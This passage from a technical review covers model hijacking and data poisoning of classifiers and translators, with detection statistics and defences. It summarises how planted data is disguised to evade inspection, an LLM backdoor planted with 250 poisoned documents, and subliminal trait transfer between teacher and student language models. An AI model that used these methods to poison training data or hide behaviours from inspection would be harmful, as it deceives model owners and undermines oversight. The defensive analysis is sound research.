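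$$S(y) = \mathrm{sim}(y, y_0) + \frac{\text{number of words in } y \text{ from the right set}}{\text{length of } y}$$

Here $y_0$ is the unedited translation and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close the two sentences are in meaning. Each planted example pairs a plain English review with its edited translation. Once the owner has trained the model, the adversary submits an ordinary review and counts the stop words from each set in the translation, giving rare words more weight.

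| Second task | Classes | Model trained only for this task | Hijacked translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 2 | 92.0% | 82.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 69.1% | 55.3% |
| Topic of news articles | 4 | 95.1% | 93.3% |

Translation quality hardly changed. The clean model scored 28.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the hijacked models scored between 28.2 and 29.0. A single translation model learned three of these tasks at once with almost no loss of accuracy. Ditto also worked on a summariser, with 90% accuracy on short film reviews and 93% on long ones. It did worse on a model that freely continues a text, probably because a free continuation depends less on what the adversary planted. Accuracy was 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

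In the simplest case, Si and colleagues also hijacked a text classifier that sorts news by topic. They gave film reviews news topics as labels and left the text unedited. The model learned to judge the reviews with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for a model trained only on reviews. The hijacked model's accuracy on news fell from 94.59% to 94.54%.

Si and colleagues report poison rates that are too low by a factor of 100. They give 0.0139% for 63,450 planted reviews alongside about 4.5 million honest sentence pairs, but the correct figure is about 1.4%. This is still far below Chameleon's 17%, although the number of planted examples is higher than Chameleon's, because the owner's dataset is so large. With half as many planted reviews, accuracy on film sentiment was 75.8%, and with a tenth as many it was 52.9%, little better than guessing. The low rate makes detection harder. With the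 detector from the earlier CIFAR-10 example, only about one alarm in five would be true here, compared with nearly four in five in that example.

The planted text has visible flaws. Ditto changed 55% of the words in the edited translations of film reviews, and in one edited summary "who becomes his slave" turned into "whom becomes an slave". Si and colleagues say that text from the web is full of such errors. They tested ONION, a defence that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. At the strictest of four thresholds, it flagged 77% of the edited translations and 51% of the clean ones, so an owner who deleted everything it flagged would lose about half of the clean data.

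### Text hidden in pictures

In *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024), the second task is to classify text, but the model accepts only pictures. The adversary converts a sentence into features with BERT, a language model, and a network called the Blender merges these features with a cover picture. The Blender is again trained with a visual loss and a semantic loss, though here both use squared differences. If the model reads digits, for example, the adversary can turn a five-star restaurant review into a slightly noisy picture and label it "4".

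Zhang and colleagues planted 5,000 pictures in each model's training set. These made up about 9% of the set for CIFAR-10 and half of it for STL-10, a smaller collection of photographs. The hijacked models sorted Chinese news into five topics with 94% to 95% accuracy and predicted the star ratings of reviews with 65% to 68% accuracy. A text classifier trained on all the available data did only 1 to 4 points better. Accuracy on the original task fell by less than 2 points. With 2,500 planted pictures, accuracy on star ratings was below 60%, and planting more than 5,000 brought no improvement.

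These numbers overstate what the image model has learned. Before building the Blender, the adversary trains BERT on the second task, so BERT's features already indicate the answer and the image model only has to tell five kinds of hidden pattern apart. When Zhang and colleagues skipped this training, second-task accuracy dropped sharply. BERT's training may also explain why the attack worked well on a simple network that reaches only 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers had expected it to fail there because the network seemed to have no spare capacity.

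Having to run BERT on every sentence before submitting it also weakens the argument from parasitic computing, because the adversary could get the answer from BERT directly. The only motive that still makes sense is to make the owner appear responsible for the second task. In Chameleon, the owner's model has to do more, since the Camouflager is never given the digits' labels.

Zhang and colleagues, who include all three inventors of Chameleon, say that the digits are visible in Chameleon's pictures and that their own disguise looks more natural. They also acknowledge that a manual check could reveal mismatched labels. To reduce this risk, the adversary trains a classifier, collects the pictures that it gets wrong with the most confidence, and chooses as covers the ones that a person would also find hard to label. A wrong label on a blurry or ambiguous picture attracts less suspicion. This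 leaves fewer covers to choose from, and 100 covers were already used 50 times each to make 5,000 planted pictures.

### When the attacker runs the training

*CAMH* (Category-Agnostic Model Hijacking) removes the limit on the number of classes, but it assumes a much more powerful adversary, one with "complete control over the model training process" (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The adversary might be a contractor who trains the model for the owner, or someone who uploads a finished model to a public marketplace. This is not data poisoning by an outsider, and the planted examples don't need a disguise because the owner never sees them.

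The adversary trains the model $f$ together with an extra layer $h$, and keeps that layer private. To classify an input $x$ for the second task, the adversary adds a fixed noise pattern $\delta$, submits the result, and passes the model's logits through the private layer:

$$z = h\big(f(x + \delta)\big)$$

The logits are ten real numbers instead of one label out of ten, so the 3.32-bit ceiling doesn't apply. He et al. report that the attack still worked when the second task had four times as many classes as the original. They measure success as the ratio of the model's performance to that of a clean model for the same task. This ratio was about 98% for the original task and stayed above 85% for the second task on most datasets.

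Searching the original data won't help an owner who has outsourced the training, since that data may be clean. But the attack's private layer needs the logits as input, so returning only labels should stop this form of the attack. The owner can also look for the noise pattern, which is the same in every malicious query.

### Five hundred pictures

Shi and colleagues' Osmosis Distillation attack hides the second task in a distilled dataset. It begins much like Chameleon. A network with two encoders merges examples of the second task with covers, using the same two losses but with adjustable weights on them.

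The adversary then compresses the resulting pictures into a much smaller set. The software cuts each picture into patches, scores how realistic and recognisable each patch is, and joins the four best into a new picture. In place of single labels, the new pictures get soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. Finally, the adversary adjusts the small set so that training on it changes a model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the full set:

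$$L_{\text{trajectory}} = \frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+i} - \theta^*_{t+g}\|_2^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+g}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\theta^*_t$ and $\theta^*_{t+g}$ are the weights at two points in training on the full set, and $\hat\theta_{t+i}$ are the weights after $i$ steps on the small set. The loss is zero if both training runs end at the same weights.

With 50 pictures per class, or 500 for a ten-class task, second-task accuracy was over 96% for ten-class tasks and over 64% for 100-class tasks. With 25 per class, it was still over 84% for ten-class tasks. The adversary worked out the weight changes on a ResNet-18, but classifiers of three other designs also learned to recognize digits from the same pictures, with 95.5% to 97.9% accuracy.

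Adapting the model on so few pictures lowers its accuracy on the original task. For CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 64% to 68% in most tests, while Salem and colleagues' clean model reached 89.7% on the full data. Shi and colleagues compare their hijacked models with clean models that also learned from 50 synthetic pictures per class, and find differences of at most 1.52 points, so by that standard the hijack is well hidden. The large loss comes from the owner's choice of such a small dataset, and an owner who has accepted that loss has no reason to suspect another cause.

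Shi and colleagues also tested what happens when the owner mixes in real data, at proportions from 1% to 90%. Up to 50%, second-task accuracy declined only a little and original-task accuracy hardly improved. Above 70%, second-task accuracy dropped sharply and original-task accuracy rose significantly. They don't define the percentage. If it is the share of real pictures in the mixed set, 70% means adding about 1,170 real pictures to the 500 synthetic ones. If it is the share of CIFAR-10's training pictures, 70% means adding 35,000. The first reading seems more likely, because under the second it would be very strange for original-task accuracy to hardly improve up to 50%.

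If that reading is right, mixing in real data is an easy remedy for anyone who can get a few thousand labelled pictures, and it also improves performance on the original task. Shi and colleagues object that people who use distilled datasets generally add only a small amount of real data, which is plausible for owners who want to save time. The attack weakens while the poison rate is still about 30%, well above the rate at which Chameleon taught digits almost perfectly. As with Ditto, the number of planted examples seems to matter at least as much as their share.

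They also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. At each step, the software calculates the weight change from each example, scales down any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection but requires more noise. With the smallest budgets, accuracy on both tasks fell to around chance or below. Both began to recover at $\varepsilon = 4$ and were close to their undefended levels at $\varepsilon = 8$. No setting removed the second task while preserving the original one.

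The mathematics of differential privacy gives little reason to expect it to stop a classifier from learning a second task from hundreds of poisoned examples. Apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $k$ examples the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so for 500 planted pictures and $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $e^{500}$, which is too large to rule out any outcome. Shi and colleagues also point out that the noise added for privacy affects honest and planted features alike.

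In March 2026, Shi and colleagues described dedicated defences against model hijacking as "currently absent". That may be slightly too strong. Their reference list includes STDLens, a 2023 system by Chow and colleagues that, according to its title, makes federated learning for object detection resilient to hijacking. The hidden-class detector of Yang and colleagues also addresses a closely related problem. These papers report the attacks only in laboratory experiments on standard research datasets. Shi and colleagues name Hugging Face and Kaggle as places where an owner might download a poisoned dataset, but they don't report finding one there.

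## Comparing new training data with trusted data

An owner who holds the training data can look for poison before training on it. One approach is to compare incoming examples with a trusted reference set, a collection that the owner has good reason to believe is clean, and ask whether both come from the same distribution. If the new batch is honest, its examples follow the same distribution $F$ as the trusted ones. If an adversary supplied some of them, the batch follows a mixture:

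$$H_0: x_i \sim F \qquad \text{or} \qquad H_1: x_i \sim (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon G$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate in the batch and $G$, which the owner doesn't know, is the distribution of the planted examples. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) uses this notation for the general problem of finding a few unusual measurements among many ordinary ones.

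A clean reference set may be hard to get. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) dismisses guaranteed clean datasets as unrealistic. That seems too pessimistic for an owner who can photograph and label a few thousand examples in-house, though a set made this way will usually be small.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) assumes only that a source was clean at some point and that someone may have poisoned it since. An owner who retrains every month on one supplier's data could use the early deliveries as a reference. The paper proposes a statistical test and reports a mathematical guarantee for attacks that achieve their intended effect. It argues that an attack can work only if the poisoned and clean distributions are not independent of each other. The paper concedes that some assumption about how poison affects a model may be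 inevitable.

### Distances, two-sample tests and labels

Nearest-neighbour distance gives each incoming picture its own score. The owner measures how far the picture $x$ is from every picture in the reference set $R$ and keeps the smallest distance:

$$d(x) = \min_{r \in R} \|x - r\|_2$$

To learn what distances are normal, the owner can hold back some trusted pictures and measure how far each one is from its nearest neighbour among the rest. If 5% of them are more than 0.6 away, a threshold of 0.6 has a false positive rate of 5%. Very small distances are also worth checking because they suggest near-copies.

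A two-sample test compares whole collections instead. A popular one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, gives 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. For $n$ trusted examples $x_i$ and $m$ new examples $y_j$, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives this estimate:

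$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq i'} k(x_i, x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq j'} k(y_j, y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{mn} \sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each collection, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If both collections come from the same distribution, the terms cancel apart from random error. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) recommends setting $\sigma$ to the median of all pairwise distances.

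The owner raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a critical value. The owner can find this value by pooling the two collections, splitting the pool at random many times and recomputing the estimate for each split. An original estimate higher than 95% of the recomputed ones is significant at the 5% level.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so any poison that changes the distribution at all has some effect on it. The effect can be tiny, though. MMD is the distance between two average points in a space that the kernel defines, and poison moves the batch's average only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $F$ to $G$. Therefore

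$$\text{MMD}^2\big(F,\, (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon G\big) = \varepsilon^2 \, \text{MMD}^2(F, G)$$

A 17% poison rate leaves about 3% of the squared distance between honest and planted examples. A rate of 0.1% leaves a millionth.

The result of the comparison also depends on which numbers represent each example. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect changes in data and got the best results from two-sample tests on the outputs of a pretrained classifier. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that such tests can give different results in different feature spaces.

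Neither nearest-neighbour distance nor MMD, as described here, uses the labels. To check the labels, the owner trains a model on the reference set and finds the probability it gives to each new picture's supplied label. A very low probability suggests that the label is wrong.

Hijacking is unusually vulnerable to this check because Chameleon's planted labels match what the pictures show only about one time in ten if the covers are random. This mismatch is hard to avoid. If every 7 labelled "horse" were disguised as a horse, the owner's model could fit the labels by recognising horses, and training would do little to teach it to recognise 7s. The ambiguous covers that Zhang and colleagues recommend make the mismatch less obvious but don't remove it.

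### How many examples a test needs

Suppose that planted pictures differ from honest ones in one measurable feature, such as the amount of fine texture, and that their average is higher by half a standard deviation ($\delta = 0.5$). The average of the whole batch then rises by $\varepsilon\delta$ standard deviations. With $n$ examples, the standard error of that average is $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. For a one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power (the chance of detecting poison that is there), the rise has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. This gives

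$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\varepsilon\,\delta}\right)^2$$

The owner needs about 860 examples at a poison rate of 17% and about 25 million at 0.1%. The table also shows the numbers for a label check, assuming the trusted model disagrees with 10% of honest labels and 90% of planted ones.

| Poison rate | Rise in the batch average | Examples needed, feature test | Examples needed, label check |
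|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.085 SD | about 860 | about 40 |
| 1% | 0.005 SD | about 250,000 | about 8,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 SD | about 25 million | about 870,000 |

The feature calculation assumes that the owner knows which feature to test, which way it moves, and its exact average and spread in honest data. It also assumes that the examples are independent and that honest data hasn't changed since the owner collected the reference set.

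An owner who doesn't know the feature can test all 512 features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, in both directions. If the owner tightens the threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, the figure of 860 examples rises only to about 3,100.

A small reference set is a bigger problem, because the owner has to estimate the honest average from it. With $m$ trusted examples and unlimited new ones, the lowest poison rate that the test can detect with 80% power is

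$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{2.487}{\delta\sqrt{m}}$$

That is 16% for 1,000 trusted examples and 5% for 10,000. To reach 0.1%, the owner would need about 25 million trusted examples as well as the new data.

An adversary can also alter the data without changing any single feature's average. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* presents an attack on the relationships between features, and assesses its stealth by comparing each feature's average separately. The paper describes tracking joint statistics as unrealistic for a defender because it would take exponentially more resources. That is true of tracking every possible combination of features, but 512 features have only 130,816 pairs, which an ordinary computer can check. MMD with a Gaussian kernel also responds to changes in the relationships between features.

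### Finding the batch and finding the examples

Detecting that a batch contains poison is often much easier than identifying the poisoned examples. In a batch of 10,000 with a 17% poison rate, the average in the example above would be 8.5 standard errors too high, leaving no real doubt that something is wrong. But a threshold on the same feature that flags 5% of the honest examples would catch only 13% of the poisoned ones. Of the 629 examples flagged, 415 would be honest. More data would make the owner more certain that the batch contains poison but wouldn't help to pick out the poisoned examples, because the two groups overlap just as much in a large batch.

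When the poison is rare but conspicuous, checking the most extreme examples works better than testing the mean. Suppose 10 examples out of 10,000 are planted and are, on average, 5 standard deviations above the honest mean. The batch mean rises by only half a standard error, so a test of the mean would probably miss them. But about eight of the ten would be more than 4 standard deviations above the honest mean, where the owner would expect only 0.3 honest examples.

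Higher criticism is a test built for such cases. It gives each example a p-value, the chance that an honest example would look at least as odd. Among honest examples, a share $t$ should have p-values below $t$. With $\hat{p}(t)$ as the observed share, the test looks for the largest excess at any threshold:

$$\text{HC} = \max_t \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(\hat{p}(t) - t\big)}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}$$

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a detection boundary that depends on how rare and how strong the contamination is. Higher criticism succeeds above this boundary, but below it, clean and contaminated collections become impossible to tell apart as they grow. These results assume idealised measurements whose distribution in honest data is known, which is rarely the case for pictures.

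Filters that use labels have had some success in identifying individual examples. Zhang and colleagues tested their own attack against a filter that computes the centre of each class from clean data and discards any example too far from the centre of its labelled class. The filter reduced second-task accuracy almost to chance, but original-task accuracy also dropped by about 15% on average, presumably because the filter discards unusual but legitimate pictures too. They also tested EPIC, which drops suspicious examples during training. It reduced second-task accuracy but left the attack effective in most cases.

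*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. The method detected nearly all the poisoned images from two attacks and removed only a small percentage of clean ones, but neither attack trained the classifier for a second task. It finds neighbours using a network's internal features, so its success depends partly on how well those features separate clean images from poisoned ones.

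### What the Chameleon distances measure

Salem and colleagues used nearest-neighbour distance to argue that their disguise works. They measured how far 1,000 plain second-task pictures and 1,000 disguised ones were from their nearest neighbours among 1,000 original pictures. The disguise reduced the average distance from 0.93 to 0.51 for digits in a CIFAR-10 dataset, and from 1.2 to 0.77 for digits in a CelebA dataset. These are falls of about 45% and 36%. The paper gives 82% and 56%, apparently because the researchers divided each difference by the smaller distance instead of the larger one.

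An owner can't judge from these averages whether the disguised pictures would pass a check, because the paper doesn't report how far a new, genuine picture is from its nearest neighbour. If that distance is typically 0.5 for CIFAR-10, an average of 0.51 would make the disguised digits very hard to detect, but if it is 0.3, most of them might stand out. The researchers also worked in batches of 100 to save memory, so each picture's "nearest" original may have been the nearest of only 100.

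Pixel distance is a poor measure of stealth. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) gives blurring as a well-known example of a change that people notice easily but that barely affects pixel distance. A faint outline of a digit could do the same, since it changes only some of the pixels, most of them slightly. Chameleon's visual loss also directly minimises the pixel difference between a disguised digit and its cover. A low pixel distance confirms that this part of the training worked, but a defender can measure something else.

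Salem and colleagues also plotted 100 pictures of each kind on a two-dimensional map, and the disguised digits appeared among the originals. Reducing thousands of pixel values to two coordinates discards a lot of information, so groups that overlap on the map may still be easy to separate in the full data.

The visible artefacts in the disguised pictures are more useful to a checker. If a person can recognise them, random inspection works well at high poison rates. At a rate of 17%, a random sample of 20 pictures has a 98% chance of including at least one planted picture. At 0.1%, someone would have to inspect about 3,000 pictures for a 95% chance. Salem and colleagues suggest several ways an adversary could make the artefacts fainter, including a second network that penalises unnatural images.

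Class counts can also change. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training pictures per class, while the eight face classes from CelebA are very unequal in size. An adversary who adds 40,000 randomly chosen faces to CIFAR-10 would make the class counts visibly uneven. Adding digits, whose classes are roughly equal in size, to the face dataset would make its counts more even. The owner can count labels with almost no effort, but an adversary can easily avoid this trace by choosing how many examples of each class to plant.

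### When a fixed number of examples is enough

If an adversary needs a fixed number of planted examples, $k$, a larger dataset makes them harder to detect. The poison rate in a dataset of $N$ examples is $k/N$, so the rise in the average, measured in standard errors, is

$$\frac{k}{N}\,\delta\,\sqrt{N} = \frac{k\,\delta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and 80% power, a test could detect the 10,000 digits that Chameleon needs if the dataset has no more than about 4 million pictures. It could detect 250 planted examples only if the dataset has no more than about 2,500.

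The number 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

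Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. If the pattern holds more widely, the proportion of poisoned examples can shrink towards zero as datasets grow, and tests of the average become useless.

There are two reasons not to apply the figure directly to hijacking. First, the documents were not hidden, so a filter for implausible text would probably find their hundreds of random tokens in a row without a sensitive test. Second, and more importantly, the models learned a simple backdoor with one response, not a second task. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data, but evidence from hijacking suggests it does. Ditto, the attack on translation models, did little better than guessing with about 6,300 planted reviews.

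### Lessons with no visible content

A model can also learn something from examples that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their main experiments, in which they instruct a "teacher" language model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats too.

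Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect with a digit classifier. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports a version of this experiment. The teacher network has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three spare ones that its training ignores. The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Its ten digit outputs receive no training. The student then classifies real handwritten digits with 54.3% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

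The student can learn digits from the spare outputs because it starts from the same weights as the teacher. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which also changes its spare outputs. When the student learns to match those outputs, its own hidden layers change in a similar way. Its output weights are still close to the teacher's, so its digit outputs begin to work. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. As Chauhan and Shah summarise it, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher on average, whatever the inputs are.

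The effect disappeared in this experiment when the student and teacher lacked a common starting point. When Chauhan and Shah gave the student a new random output layer, its accuracy fell to 9%. The student's accuracy also fell to chance when they trained the teacher so aggressively that its weights drifted far from the shared start, although the teacher still recognised 95% of digits.

Inspecting the noise images would not help an owner detect the second task, because everything the student learned about digits came from the three numbers attached to each image. A working hijack would be harder to achieve, because noise would stand out in a collection of photographs, the student had no original task to preserve, and an ordinary classifier has no spare outputs to train. The shared starting point is easier to arrange, since many owners adapt a public pretrained model that an adversary can also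 download.

Later experiments with language models suggest that a shared start helps but isn't always necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found no advantage for a shared start in any of eight comparisons. It attributes transfer in its experiments to relationships between tokens that separately trained models come to share.

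Training data with no visible sign of a teacher model's bias can still contain a statistical one. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number came first in an answer. Training on these synthetic sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. An owner who has sequences from an unbiased model can use a two-sample test to compare their number frequencies with those in the new data.

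Removing one suspicious statistic from a dataset may not stop a trait from transferring. *A balloon effect* (2026) resampled the numbers to eliminate one statistic that carried the trait, and found no detectable reduction in transfer. A wider ban on what the teacher could write cut transfer to 26%. An owner who finds one suspicious statistic would therefore be safer discarding the whole dataset than correcting it.

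### Who supplied each example

A provenance record lists who supplied each example, when and from where, ideally with a cryptographic hash that reveals later changes. The record's main statistical benefit is that the owner can test each contributor's data separately.

Suppose 500 contributors each supply 20,000 pictures, and half of one contributor's pictures are planted. The poison rate is 0.1% in the full set of 10 million, and the feature test from earlier would miss the poison about half the time. The rate is 50% in that contributor's pictures, so a sample of about 330 is enough to detect the poison, even after the owner lowers the false positive rate to 0.01% to allow for 500 tests. If the alarm is correct, the owner also knows which data to remove.

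Limiting how many examples each contributor can supply forces the adversary to use more accounts. With a limit of 100, planting 10,000 examples takes at least 100 accounts. This could be a serious obstacle in a project where every member is a known hospital, but not on a website where anyone can register. The limit would hardly affect an attack that needs only 250 examples, since three accounts would be enough. It also weakens the separate tests of each account. An adversary who makes only 10% of each account's examples malicious shifts the average of 100 examples by half a standard error, which is too little to detect.

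With web data, it is unclear who counts as a contributor. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of DOLMA, a common training set for language models. A record that gives only "Wikipedia" as the source would not distinguish the attacker's edits from everyone else's. Provenance also helps little when the owner adapts a model on a single downloaded dataset, as in the attack by Shi and colleagues, because all the examples have the same source and the owner still has to decide whether to trust it.

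### Honest data changes too

A two-sample test detects harmless changes in the data as readily as it detects poisoned data. For example, new phones take different pictures, and a photo service receives more photos of snow in December than in July. Testing contributors separately causes more false alarms, because honest contributors also differ from one another.

Large samples don't help distinguish poisoning from harmless changes in the data. The test that needs 25 million examples to detect a 0.1% poison rate does so by detecting a rise of 0.0005 standard deviations. A harmless change of the same size would also trigger the test 80% of the time, and few real data sources are stable enough to avoid changes that small.

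Some owners expect such alarms and respond by retraining. Malware classifiers, for example, go out of date as malicious programs change, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* is about detecting these changes so that the owner can update the model. But if the new data differs because an adversary poisoned it, retraining on it helps the adversary by training the model on the poison.

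*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes equivalence tests, which handle small, harmless changes better than ordinary tests do. An ordinary test assumes that the two distributions are the same, so a batch can pass simply because it is small. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by more than a margin the owner chooses, and the batch passes only if the data provide enough evidence against this assumption. However, the margin must be wide enough to allow harmless changes, which also leaves room for some poisoned examples. If the owner tolerates a change of 0.01 standard deviations, planted examples that differ by half a standard deviation can make up 2% of the batch without exceeding the margin, however much data the owner collects.

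After an alarm, the owner still has to find out what changed. Rabanser and colleagues found it helpful to train a second classifier to tell new examples from trusted ones, because the examples it most confidently classifies as new show what the change looks like. The owner can then run a label check on those examples. If the change comes from a new camera, the predictions of a model trained on trusted data should still match most of the labels, whereas they would differ from about nine in ten of the labels on Chameleon's pictures. Legitimate data can also fail this check. If a new supplier labels pickups "truck" and the reference set labels them "automobile", the model's predictions will differ from nearly all of those labels, and somebody will have to look at the pictures to find out why.

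## Finding poisoned examples through the model's internal features

An owner who trained the model and kept the data can run every training example back through the network and examine the resulting internal features. These can reveal poisoned examples that are hard to detect from the raw pictures. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy using features, but only 58.6% using pixels. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also found that its method worked on features and failed on pixels. Both papers are about backdoors, so they don't show how well the methods work for hijacking.

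### Why examples with the same label separate

Suppose the training images labeled "horse" include ordinary pictures of horses and some planted pictures of frogs with a white square in the corner. The trained network labels both kinds "horse", but it responds to the animal's shape in the horse pictures and to the square in the frog pictures. Chen and colleagues argue that this difference should be visible in the hidden layers. Tran and colleagues add that training amplifies the difference, because the square alone is enough to predict the label and so the network learns to respond strongly to the square.

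Clean images in a class such as "horse" also differ from one another, but training never requires the network to distinguish between kinds of horse. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the features still separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.9% accuracy. Tran and colleagues got a similar result after merging cats and dogs into a "pets" class.

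Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, describe another intuition. A backdoor has little to do with the original task, so the model in effect learns two unrelated tasks and need not represent their examples similarly. This intuition seems to fit hijacking even better than backdoors, since a hijacked model actually learns a second task.

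### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues train the network on the untrusted data as usual and record the last hidden layer's output for every training example. Within each label, they reduce each output to ten numbers and divide the examples into two clusters with k-means. K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

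K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the owner still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three checks:

- Relative size. Clean classes tend to split into roughly equal halves, so a small cluster is suspicious.
- Silhouette score. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and a high value means that the two clusters are well separated.
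- Exclusionary reclassification. The owner trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of examples that get their own label and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below 1, the cluster is probably poison.

The checks were tested on ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with a poisoned and a clean version of each. The table shows the range of results.

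| Measurement | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reclassification score, $l/p$ | 0–0.13 | 3.5–316 |
| Share of the removed cluster that gets its own label | 0–5% | 57–100% |

Only reclassification separates poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin, and it requires training another model. One traffic-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. Ten clean classes are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if none triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 26% (one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

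The digit experiment resembles hijacking in part. Chen and colleagues poisoned all ten classes, relabelling a marked 0 as "1", a marked 1 as "2", and so on up to a marked 9, which became "0". The mark therefore led to ten different answers, enough to count as a second task as defined earlier. Clustering worked almost perfectly when 10%, 15% or 33% of the data was poisoned. However, the second task relied on the model's existing ability to read digits, and every planted digit had the same mark, whereas a hijack has no such fixed mark for the owner to find.

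### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also examine one label at a time, but they look for a single direction in which the features vary unusually widely. Let $R(x_i)$ be the features of example $x_i$ and $\hat{R}$ the average for its label. The owner subtracts the average from every example's features and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction $v$ with the largest variance. Each example then gets an outlier score:

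$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The owner removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

To see why poison affects $v$, suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with this label is poisoned. The clean features have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance $\Sigma_D$, the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$, and $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$ is the gap between the means. The overall mean is

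$$\mu_F = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_D + \varepsilon\mu_W$$

The clean mean is therefore $\varepsilon\Delta$ away from the overall mean, and the poisoned mean is $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ away in the opposite direction. Measured around the overall mean, each group has its own covariance plus a term for this offset:

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\big(\Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top\big) + \varepsilon\big(\Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top\big)$$

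$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only along the line between the two means. If it is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues prove that this happens if neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction and

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

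There is then a cut-off distance from the overall mean, measured along $v$, with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples within it.

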